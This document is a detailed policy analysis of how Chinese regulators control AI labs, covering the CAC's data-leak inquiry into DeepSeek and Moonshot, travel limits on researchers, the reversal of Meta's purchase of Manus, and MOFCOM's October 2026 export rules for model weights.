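On September 22 The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating both labs. According to Stan, the CAC had summoned all seven companies but soon focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials went to both labs' offices and questioned executives and staff, according to press reports relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題*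 (2026). The officials feared that military, police and company data had reached the United States in breach of Chinese data law. When the story broke, neither lab had commented publicly and the CAC hadn't decided on a penalty.

The DeepSeek inquiry is good evidence that the CAC will quickly confront prominent labs, even when the state has an interest in their success. News that officials had questioned staff came less than two weeks after Anthropic's report.

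The CAC's choice of targets also suggests that it was more concerned about Chinese data leaving the country than about labs copying an American model. Anthropic attributed by far the largest number of exchanges to Alibaba, but the CAC didn't focus on Alibaba. If it had mainly objected to copying, it would probably have started there.

The case's implications for monitoring depend on whether officials already knew. If they didn't, the regulator learned from a foreign competitor that two closely watched labs had sent millions of requests abroad. But Sputnik also reports that American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies had said on September 8 that Beijing might have known about Chinese distillation campaigns. Some part of the government could have known about the copying without knowing that it involved users' conversations. Either way, registration doesn't seem to have alerted the CAC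 to where the data was going.

### Could the same gate stop a dangerous model?

Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, argues that Beijing would need new technical standards but no new legal theory to regulate a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos. Mythos is so good at hacking that Anthropic, its developer, first gave it only to selected organisations. The CAC already decides what evidence a company must provide before launching a model. He says it could also require labs to disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities, review models again after retraining, and set conditions on who may use them.

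Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing checks, and the history of the rules supports him. The CAC extended registration from recommendation systems to image generators and then to chatbots, and in 2025 it added labelling to the same procedure. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI companions that again rely on registration. Sheehan sees an early sign of cyber tests in a July 2026 campaign against problem AI applications, during which MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

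*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators could surely also require tests for dangerous capabilities, because they already enforce content rules far more burdensome than anything American companies face.

This seems right about legal authority but too optimistic about expertise. An official with a keyword list and a few hundred questions can judge whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network over dozens of steps requires a realistic network, enough computing power and people who know how to get the most out of the model. API access would be enough for some of this work, but without the weights the CAC would struggle to learn what a user could do after removing the safeguards.

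Self-reporting is also riskier for hacking ability than for political content. A lab that submits misleading results about political content will probably be caught, because millions of users can take a screenshot of a bad answer. But if it understates its model's hacking ability, no one may find out until the model is used in an attack. A related problem, according to one contributor to ChinaTalk's scenarios for a Chinese Mythos, is that the people with enough expertise to brief the government all have a stake in the AI race.

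The legal trigger would also need some attention, because a model sold only to a few software companies might have little influence on public opinion and still be excellent at finding flaws in a bank's systems. Officials could probably close this gap if they wanted to, since the CAC reads its rules broadly and the amended Cybersecurity Law gives it a better starting point than it had in 2023.

Whether they want to is harder to judge. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios ChinaTalk published in July 2026 under the same title as the interview, one writer observes that the government doesn't seem to check releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both apparently came out without close scrutiny. Three of the writers give a 45% to 65% chance of a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies get access first, and a 20% to 45% chance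 of minimal intervention. A fourth thinks the state would most likely keep such a model secret.

Complacency could delay a change, since a system with so many forms and tests can easily look more complete than it is. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that many Chinese experts considered the country's AI governance already fairly comprehensive, and that people in the industry were thinking mostly about chips, filing requirements and content compliance.

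If the CAC adds capability tests, it will have less room for error than it has with content, because it can order a lab to correct a chatbot's answers but can't recall published weights.

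## Control over researchers, investors and company sales

Officials can also control a lab by keeping its researchers in the country and deciding who may own the company. Since early 2025 they have reportedly done both, mostly through unpublished instructions. The main exception came in April 2026, when Beijing issued a public order cancelling the sale of the startup Manus to Meta.

### From advice to prior approval

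The travel limits began as advice. On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a Reuters summary of the story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials discouraged executives from visiting the US and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, once home, brief officials on what they had done and whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, and that Washington would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. The Decoder adds that the instructions came from authorities in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province,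 and that there was no formal ban.

The practice predated the story, since one founder had cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though Timsina's account contains no evidence that officials told him to.

In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek executives had imposed a stricter rule, forbidding some of the employees who develop its models to travel abroad freely. According to NDTV, which relayed the story, DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. The stated reason, as dev.ua quotes it, was to protect "confidential information that may constitute commercial or even state secrets".

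It is unclear whether the company or the state gave this order. The Information's opening account attributes the travel rule to company executives and only a separate screening of investors to the provincial government. NDTV describes the whole episode as the government tightening control, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves the question open. DeepSeek had just become world-famous and had its own reasons to keep its engineers from leaving. Its executives could have acted alone, passed on an instruction, or guessed what officials would want.

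In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies now required some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. According to the full text, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), some private-sector engineers had long had to report their trips but hadn't necessarily needed permission. Beijing has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but applying such limits to private companies was new. Officials also chose whom to restrict according to their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or employer.

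On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel controls to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, writes that the controls cover even short holidays but are not a total ban, and that it is unclear whether officials apply the same standard to every family.

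### How far to trust anonymous sources

All four of these stories rest on people who wouldn't give their names.

| Date and claim | First outlet | Sources | What remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: advice to avoid the US | Wall Street Journal | People familiar with the matter | China's State Council Information Office didn't immediately respond to Reuters |
| March 2025: DeepSeek limits staff travel | The Information | Three people familiar with the company | Who gave the order, and how many employees it covered |
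| May 2026: prior approval at private firms | Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond; the number affected is unknown |
| September 2026: approval for some relatives | Bloomberg | Unnamed people, two of whom described notices to specialists | Whether it covers every listed person's family |

Many outlets carried these stories, but nearly all were repeating one of four articles by three newsrooms, so the volume of coverage is poor evidence for them. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, notes that when Reuters relayed the May 2026 story, it said it couldn't immediately verify it.

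Secondhand coverage also introduced errors. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says Bloomberg reported that researchers at more private companies were handing over their passports, but the Bloomberg text that ThePrint republished mentions held passports only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek passport story to 2026, a year too late, and gives no source for its figure of several thousand affected researchers.

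Still, the core claim is probably true. Three newsrooms described the same tightening over 19 months, and each step modestly extended rules that already applied to state firms and sensitive researchers. In July 2026 the government published a regulation linking exit bans to technology security, so officials were clearly paying attention to the subject. It seems very likely that some leading researchers need permission to travel, but how many is unknown. It is also unknown how often officials refuse, since none of these accounts describes a refusal under the approval system.

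### Passports, secrets and exit bans

Holding someone's passport is the least formal way to keep them in the country. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish an employer's internal approval requirements and holding of passports from an exit ban. Border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. The Next Web argues that taking passports is in practice an exit ban without judicial review. That seems fair, because an engineer without a passport can't board an international flight even without a formal ban.

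State-secrets law provides a firmer basis for restricting travel. People in classified posts in China need approval before they go abroad, and officials could extend that requirement to private engineers by treating their work as secret. The reason given for DeepSeek's rule suggests this approach, but it isn't known whether officials have formally classified any of its staff.

A formal exit ban is the strongest of these tools. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allowed central government departments to bar citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security. A further regulation, available in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, MOFCOM and other departments may bar a citizen from leaving for violating export-control,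 technology-trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, although the other bans it creates last from six months to three years. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, but they needn't do so if it could affect national security, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

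Experts disagree about how much this regulation allows. 吳 presents it as the legal basis for later measures such as the extension to families. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, thinks it clearly permits a ban on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they haven't broken a specific rule. Song and Guan think a ban under the technology clause requires a violation, so officials couldn't impose one merely because of a person's job or employer. They also say the regulation creates no new system of exit approval.

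The text supports Song and Guan. An executive's daughter who wants to spend a week in Thailand has not violated any export control, so the approval system that Bloomberg described probably rests on the older national-security power, on secrecy duties, or on no published rule. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

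The legal basis matters for judging the state's capacity, because officials who can act without a published rule can also act quickly against a danger that existing rules don't cover. It may not matter much to a researcher deciding whether to book a flight.

### Who may invest

In the same March 2025 story, two people other than the three who described the travel rule told The Information that the Zhejiang government had begun screening DeepSeek's potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. Such screening gives officials a say well before any shares change hands, and investors they turn away at this stage have no formal decision to challenge.

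DeepSeek eventually took outside money. Its first fundraising brought in Tencent, the national AI investment fund and the battery maker CATL, according to Fortune (2026). All three are Chinese, but we can't tell whether officials chose them or DeepSeek preferred them anyway.

Control over foreign money has since spread to other labs. The Next Web reported that in late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital in coming funding rounds unless they had clearance. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how the securities regulator was also tightening its treatment of companies that list through offshore holding companies, which Chinese startups have often used to raise money abroad. Moonshot and several others were considering moving their registration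 back to the mainland.

### The sale of Manus

Both changes came around the time of the Manus order. Manus sells an AI agent, a program that can do tasks such as coding an app with little supervision. A Chinese disputes lawyer traced the company's history in an analysis published by Chambers. Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, developed the early version. In spring 2025 the business raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. It then moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

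On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would work with other agencies to assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. In March the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that officials then told them not to leave China during the review, although they could travel within the country. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*, the Financial Times had three sources for the summons and two for the travel limit.

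Even in this case, the form of the restriction is disputed. The Wall Street Journal called it guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and on 2 April MOFCOM said it wasn't aware of the situation. The distinction between guidance and a ban probably mattered little to the two founders, because they needed the government's approval to keep their deal.

On 27 April the NDRC's investment-review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the order was one sentence long and didn't name Meta, the buyer. The order gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that Beijing had never publicly used this review mechanism.

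The buyer was American and the company Singaporean, so the legal reasoning matters for any lab considering a move abroad. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a company. The Chambers analysis infers that officials treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale as a single matter, in which Meta was indirectly buying something Chinese. A founder therefore can't assume that moving a company abroad will put it beyond Beijing's authority, and nobody has said how many years abroad or how much foreign research would be enough.

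Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026), but carried out the order. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, a group including Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it.

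Beijing undid a completed sale to Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, in about four months. This is strong evidence that it can reverse such deals, though it succeeded partly because officials could reach the founders in person. We don't know how much that influenced Meta, but an AI company is worth much less to a buyer if its chief executive and chief scientist can't leave China.

The buyback did not fully restore Manus's earlier ownership. Benchmark, an American firm, had been the largest shareholder before the sale. According to a person close to Manus cited by Caixin, Benchmark took no part in the buyback, and Tencent acquired its former stake and became the largest shareholder. Chinese officials may have wanted Benchmark out, but US limits on investment in Chinese AI could equally explain why it stayed away.

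It was also impossible to take back what Meta had learned. The two companies had been joined for about five months before Meta cut off access to its data systems. The Chambers analysis casts doubt on whether companies can completely delete shared data or cleanly separate merged teams.

### Leaks, poaching and foreign ownership

Neither officials nor their sources have cited the possible dangers of AI as a reason for these measures. The travel limits are meant to stop people from leaking technology and, in the early reports, from being detained abroad. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China's wish to keep its talent was hardly surprising when American companies offer salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

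The Manus order has no official explanation, so lawyers have had to infer one. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that officials worried about losing technology, China-linked data and skilled people, and about companies moving offshore to escape regulation. Zhou thinks the most important reason was perhaps their determination to protect China's competitive position in AI. The Chambers analysis adds that the order both protects domestic industry and warns other founders against building a product with Chinese resources and then selling it to a large American company.

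Beijing seems to want Manus to keep developing AI agents under Chinese ownership. That explains the order more simply than a worry about dangerous AI presented as a concern about leaks. A government that feared agents might well want to limit who can build them, but Meta and its American competitors were already doing so, and keeping Manus away from Meta did little to contain the technology. The order also set no published conditions on what Manus may develop. In its September announcement, the company promised to "push the boundaries of what general AI agents can do", which would be an odd outcome for a policy of restraint.

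The travel limits could make restraint harder. If China and the United States agreed to slow down, each would want its experts to meet the other's and judge whether the promises were credible. Researchers who need permission for each trip, or who expect to be interviewed about everyone they met, will probably have fewer of those conversations.

### What this changes for competition at home

The measures keep people and companies inside China, but none is reported to stop a researcher from moving between Chinese labs, such as from DeepSeek to ByteDance. They may make it harder for foreign labs to hire these researchers, and they probably intensify domestic competition for staff, because more of the best people remain available to Chinese employers.

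Selling to an American company is now much riskier for founders, so they have to find a Chinese buyer or sell shares to the public, and both routes reward fast-growing labs. Tencent is the clearest beneficiary so far, since it became the largest shareholder in Manus the same summer it invested in DeepSeek. Over time, such control could leave more startups dependent on a few large Chinese technology companies, which would change who competes with whom but wouldn't necessarily slow the labs down.

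Bloomberg notes that the travel limits may also make it harder for AI firms to recruit and keep people, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. This is a weakness of a list based on importance, because a talented 25-year-old who expects to be on it in three years has a good reason to leave now. Yang and Osawa report in *China's Probe of Meta's Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* that the investigation also led some startups to consider leaving China or moving some operations to Singapore. The later order made moving only part of a company look riskier, so a founder who still wants to sell to a foreign buyer may decide to start the company abroad.

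Officials could also use some of these tools to monitor or slow dangerous AI projects. To choose people by importance, they need to know who does the critical work inside each lab, which the CAC's registration forms don't show, and that knowledge would help them monitor a dangerous project. Control over funding could be even more useful, since training a frontier model is expensive and a lab that can't raise money will eventually have to slow down. But the April instruction, as reported, concerned only where the money came from. A lab could still raise as much as Chinese backers would give it and spend it all on a faster training run.

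## Control over model weights that leave the country

Officials can't reverse the publication of a model's weights the way they can lift an exit ban, reopen a suspended service or, as with Manus, undo a sale months after it closed. The weights are a set of files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a commentary on very large models. At one byte per parameter, a full copy takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes far more expensive equipment. If a lab uploads the weights and officials order it to take them down a day later, the copies other people have made remain, many of them abroad.

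Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint for Beijing is the lab's decision to publish. Officials can punish a lab after a release because its founder and engineers live in China, but this can only deter the next release. Beijing's authority over open weights therefore depends on labs going to officials before they publish. The CAC's registration rules are a poor way to make them do so because they cover services rather than weight files.

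### The consultations of June and July

In the summer of 2026, MOFCOM asked labs what a better rule might look like. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June onwards, led by MOFCOM with the state planning agency taking part, about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 8 July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were rapidly catching up with the frontier.

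The Financial Times reported the talks on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Two people involved said MOFCOM had spoken to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. The regulators wanted to keep the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star startups. Lawyers had inferred much the same motive for the Manus order three months earlier, and it has little to do with dangerous models.

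TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that industry participants warned regulators about tighter controls, and that downloadable weights had helped Chinese models spread abroad. Open weights are a large part of how the labs win users outside China, so they had a lot to lose. A ban on foreign downloads would also have been close to a ban on open weights, because a file that anyone in China can download will soon reach someone in another country.

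Officials had not yet settled on anything. Gradient Flow found no published regulation, only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The tiers under discussion ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Tiers let officials ignore thousands of small models and concentrate on a handful. But someone has to assign each model to a tier before its release, using a measure that tracks what the state is worried about. A model's rank against its competitors is a reasonable measure if the worry is losing valuable technology, but if the state is worried about what people might do with the model, rank matters much less than harmful capabilities, such as being able to hack into a bank.

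In August, the leadership's position on open weights was still unclear. Xi had called in July for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to keep releasing weights regardless of the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed, concluding that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance development and security. He pointed out that the next of Xi's four points on AI called for stronger risk awareness and for "security and controllability", and that Chinese leaders have long insisted on having both development and security even when the two conflict. The October rules support his reading, since they contain a good deal of both.

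### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which combines a proposal with a duty that took effect immediately (商务部 2026).

The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first file an export registration with MOFCOM. This requirement began on the day of the announcement and continues past the 15 November deadline for public comment, until the revised catalogue takes effect.

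MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* relays the ministry's explanation of the catalogue's tiers, given during an earlier revision: companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and may export everything else freely, though they must register the contract.

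The previous revision, in July 2025, added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation with a short introduction, takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. That explanation doesn't fit AI very well, because the best Chinese models still trail the American ones by months. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state-media report, give the more general aim of protecting national security and preventing core technologies from leaving.

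The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict 26. For AI, the dividing line depends on what went into the technology and what it is for:

| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by training data | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on its "important data" |
| Agents | Built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Above a set level of performance |
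| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

The hacking examples come from a MOFCOM spokesperson's answers to reporters, which 凤凰网 published in full. The other two rows come from *谭谈:“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Core data and important data are grades of sensitivity in Chinese law. According to the account, the data rule applies to models of any size, so a small model trained on military records could face a stricter rule than the largest chatbot in the country.

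### What a lab has to file

A lab must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, before it licenses the technology for use abroad, and before a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller. MOFCOM can extend the duty to any other case by sending a notice. Publishing weights counts as licensing for use abroad, because the attached licence lets foreigners use the model. The rule on foreign owners and controllers would require registration before a sale like that of Manus closed, so MOFCOM wouldn't have to start an inquiry afterwards.

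The filing mainly covers the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. These items suit a factory licensing a process to a foreign partner much better than they suit an open release, which is free and has no particular recipient. None of the main items is a test result, so a lab could fill them all in truthfully without telling MOFCOM whether its model can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software.

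The announcement also doesn't require a lab to wait for a set period or for approval. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On paper, then, export registration is a weaker check than the CAC's model registration, in which officials test the product and can refuse it.

Still, a lab would be unwise to ignore the announcement. It doesn't mention penalties, but under the exit regulation of September 2026, a breach of technology-trade rules can lead to an exit ban. A founder who published a listed model without filing might therefore risk being barred from leaving China as well as being fined.

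### Three tests for a powerful model

Apart from the rule on sensitive data, the draft uses three numerical tests to identify powerful models. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities place it among the top ten in the world. Yuyuan Tantian describes the tests as a way to spare companies from guessing what regulators want.

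A lab knows a model's compute and parameter count before release, and an official can check both without understanding much about what the model does. But compute and parameter count are only rough guides to ability. Labs keep finding ways to get more out of smaller models, and a company that wanted to stay off the list could build a model just under the threshold, with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking test covers that gap but is much harder to apply. Yuyuan Tantian doesn't name a ranking, and different rankings give different results. A lab also has to register before it publishes, so it has to predict where outsiders will rank the model.

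A more serious problem for restraint is that a top-ten test ranks models against each other. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis ranking in July, but by early December, on harder tests, no Chinese model was in the top ten. If MOFCOM used this ranking, no Chinese model would now meet the ability test, although the models are no less able to do harm. A limit meant to contain dangerous abilities would be based on what a model can do, so one that loosens whenever foreign competitors pull ahead makes more sense as protection for valuable technology.

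### Kimi K3 under the draft

K3 shows why the draft needs more than one test. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% above the size limit, but its training compute could easily be below the compute limit. Most models this large use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter in use for each token of training data.

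Suppose, for illustration, that K3 uses 50 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training would have taken 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 9% of the 10²⁶ compute limit. If K3 instead used all its parameters for every token, it would cross the limit after about 6 trillion tokens. So a lab can build a very large model while staying far below the limit, and a rule based on compute alone would miss it.

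This assumes the size test counts all of a model's parameters. If it counted only the parameters in use at one time, K3 would fall far short of the threshold in the invented example, and so would almost every other model built this way.

Few models are as large as K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 would also qualify, with 3.5 trillion parameters according to 钛媒体. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is too small to qualify by size. ITBear's *深圳深智城集团助力国产算力新飞跃* (2026) gives that figure and describes how a Shenzhen state company trained the model further on Chinese chips. V4 Pro could still qualify through one of the other tests or because of its training data.

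Meeting a test doesn't stop Moonshot from doing business abroad. It makes K3 a restricted technology, and what happens next depends on how the model leaves China. The spokesperson's answers distinguish several routes:

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment once the catalogue is final |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or hosted software | Not a technology export |
| As a light version running on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
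| From the lab's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, can be automatic |
| From a new open release of the weights | Licence needed, automatic |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

### Why API access falls outside

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. When someone in Brazil uses K3 through an API, the weights stay on Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot can see the request, change the model or close the account. If a Brazilian bank installs K3 on its own machines, Moonshot and Beijing lose most of that control.

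ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) makes the same distinction between using a service and transferring the technology behind it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft covers overseas deployment but excludes API access. The API exemption protects most of the money the labs make abroad without transferring technology, so they have little reason to fight the rest of the draft.

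The exemption weakens protection of technology because a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, as Anthropic accused Chinese labs of doing with Claude. It does even less to prevent misuse, since a criminal abroad can use an API to write an attack and the export rules would not apply to the lab whose model answered. Any check on that would have to come from the lab or from the CAC's rules for services, which don't yet include tests of hacking ability.

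### Open weights get the easy route

In July officials were discussing limits on foreign downloads of open weights, but in October they proposed automatic licences for new open releases of restricted AI technology. The spokesperson described the procedure as "即报即出", roughly "file and go". The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers.

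The exclusion is partly practical, since MOFCOM can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and requiring a licence for them would burden law-abiding companies without stopping the weights from spreading. But it covers only what a lab has published. Releasing a model's weights doesn't put its training methods in the public domain, so a lab could still need a licence to sell those methods to a foreign partner.

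Together, the two provisions make it easier to release a model's weights to the whole world than to one foreign customer. If Moonshot wants to install an unpublished model on a foreign bank's servers, it needs an ordinary licence, which MOFCOM could refuse. If it publishes the same weights, it gets a licence automatically, and the bank can then download them without one. A government mainly worried about what people might do with a powerful model would have made publication harder to license than the installation, because the bank is a known customer with a contract and anyone can download published weights.

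The order makes more sense as industrial policy. Open release builds a large foreign following for Chinese models, and the spokesperson presented it as part of an open-source ecosystem that China wants to support. A private transfer to a single company gives away technology without that benefit. Judging by the draft, the leadership seems to consider the spread of Chinese weights a gain and the private transfer of Chinese know-how a loss.

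The labs' lobbying probably helped too. Two lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who joined the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the control points for some AI items had kept changing since the first draft to keep up with the industry, and that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is close to the state and was trying to calm foreign customers, so it had reason to make the process sound harmonious. But the change between July and October also suggests that the companies had influence, and it resembles 2023, when the CAC softened its generative AI rules between the draft and the final version.

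### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers both open publication and overseas licensing for some recent models and some unreleased ones.

ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, which is a little misleading, because the two labs completed a filing and their models were available abroad long before. Foreign customers may not care about the difference. An analyst at a large brokerage told 财联社 that many foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models carried a legal risk, and that a working procedure should increase their trust. The founder of a startup that sells to foreign businesses said smaller companies had previously had to guess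 where the limits were and had held back to be safe. Both sources are unnamed and work in an industry that benefits from optimism about exports, but the argument is plausible. More Chinese models could well go abroad under a clear filing procedure than did under vague rules.

A week for registration is enough time to check a form, but very little to test whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, unless officials had the model well in advance. MiniMax also registered models it hadn't yet released, which would give MOFCOM some warning of what is coming. The CAC's rules don't provide that warning until a lab wants to launch a service.

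Z.ai made the weights for GLM-5.3 downloadable at about the same time, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October. Z.ai may have filed first, or it may have judged that the model wasn't on the list. Either way, the new duty didn't stop the release.

### Closing the models or licensing their spread

Some people outside China took the announcement as a sign that Chinese labs will eventually stop releasing open weights. They have some grounds for this, since officials considered limiting downloads during the consultations and could easily return to the idea. MOFCOM grants the automatic licence for open releases at its discretion and could withdraw it by changing one line of the catalogue. Every lab with a model above the thresholds would then have to ask permission to publish. The spokesperson also promised to keep adjusting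 the list, giving the example of removing technologies that are no longer advanced, but the ministry could use the same power to add technologies.

The opposite reading is that Beijing is licensing the spread of its models and wants a record of it. Yuyuan Tantian supports this reading, arguing that the catalogue is meant to draw boundaries rather than restrict exports. The account notes that the ministry explained what it would leave alone at greater length than what it would control. The spokesperson said most AI technology would remain free to export, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Official reassurance is weak evidence by itself, but the automatic licences, the exclusion for public technology and the quick registrations are better evidence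 because one would expect them from a government that wants the releases to continue.

Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), combines the two: Beijing isn't stopping the outflow now, but it is making clear that it can. This seems the best description of the October draft, which licenses the spread of open weights today while giving officials a list of who is publishing what and a way to restrict publication later. A sudden order to stop publishing would now need a change to an existing procedure, rather than the new procedure it would have needed before October.

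Chinese officials could control the labs more easily than the models already released. They could stop DeepSeek from publishing its next set of weights, and DeepSeek would almost certainly obey. But the previous set would remain on hard drives around the world, and foreign developers could keep improving it. The longer Beijing waits to restrict releases, the more capable the models it can no longer withdraw will be.

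MOFCOM gave danger as a reason, which officials had not done for the travel limits or the Manus order. The spokesperson said AI should be kept "始终处于人类控制之下" (always under human control) and technology should be prevented from spreading improperly or getting out of control. The spokesperson's main example was AI-driven malicious code, which criminals or hostile groups could use against critical infrastructure, harming China and "人类共同安全" (the common security of humanity). This reasoning is closer to restraint than anything in the CAC's 31 content risks.

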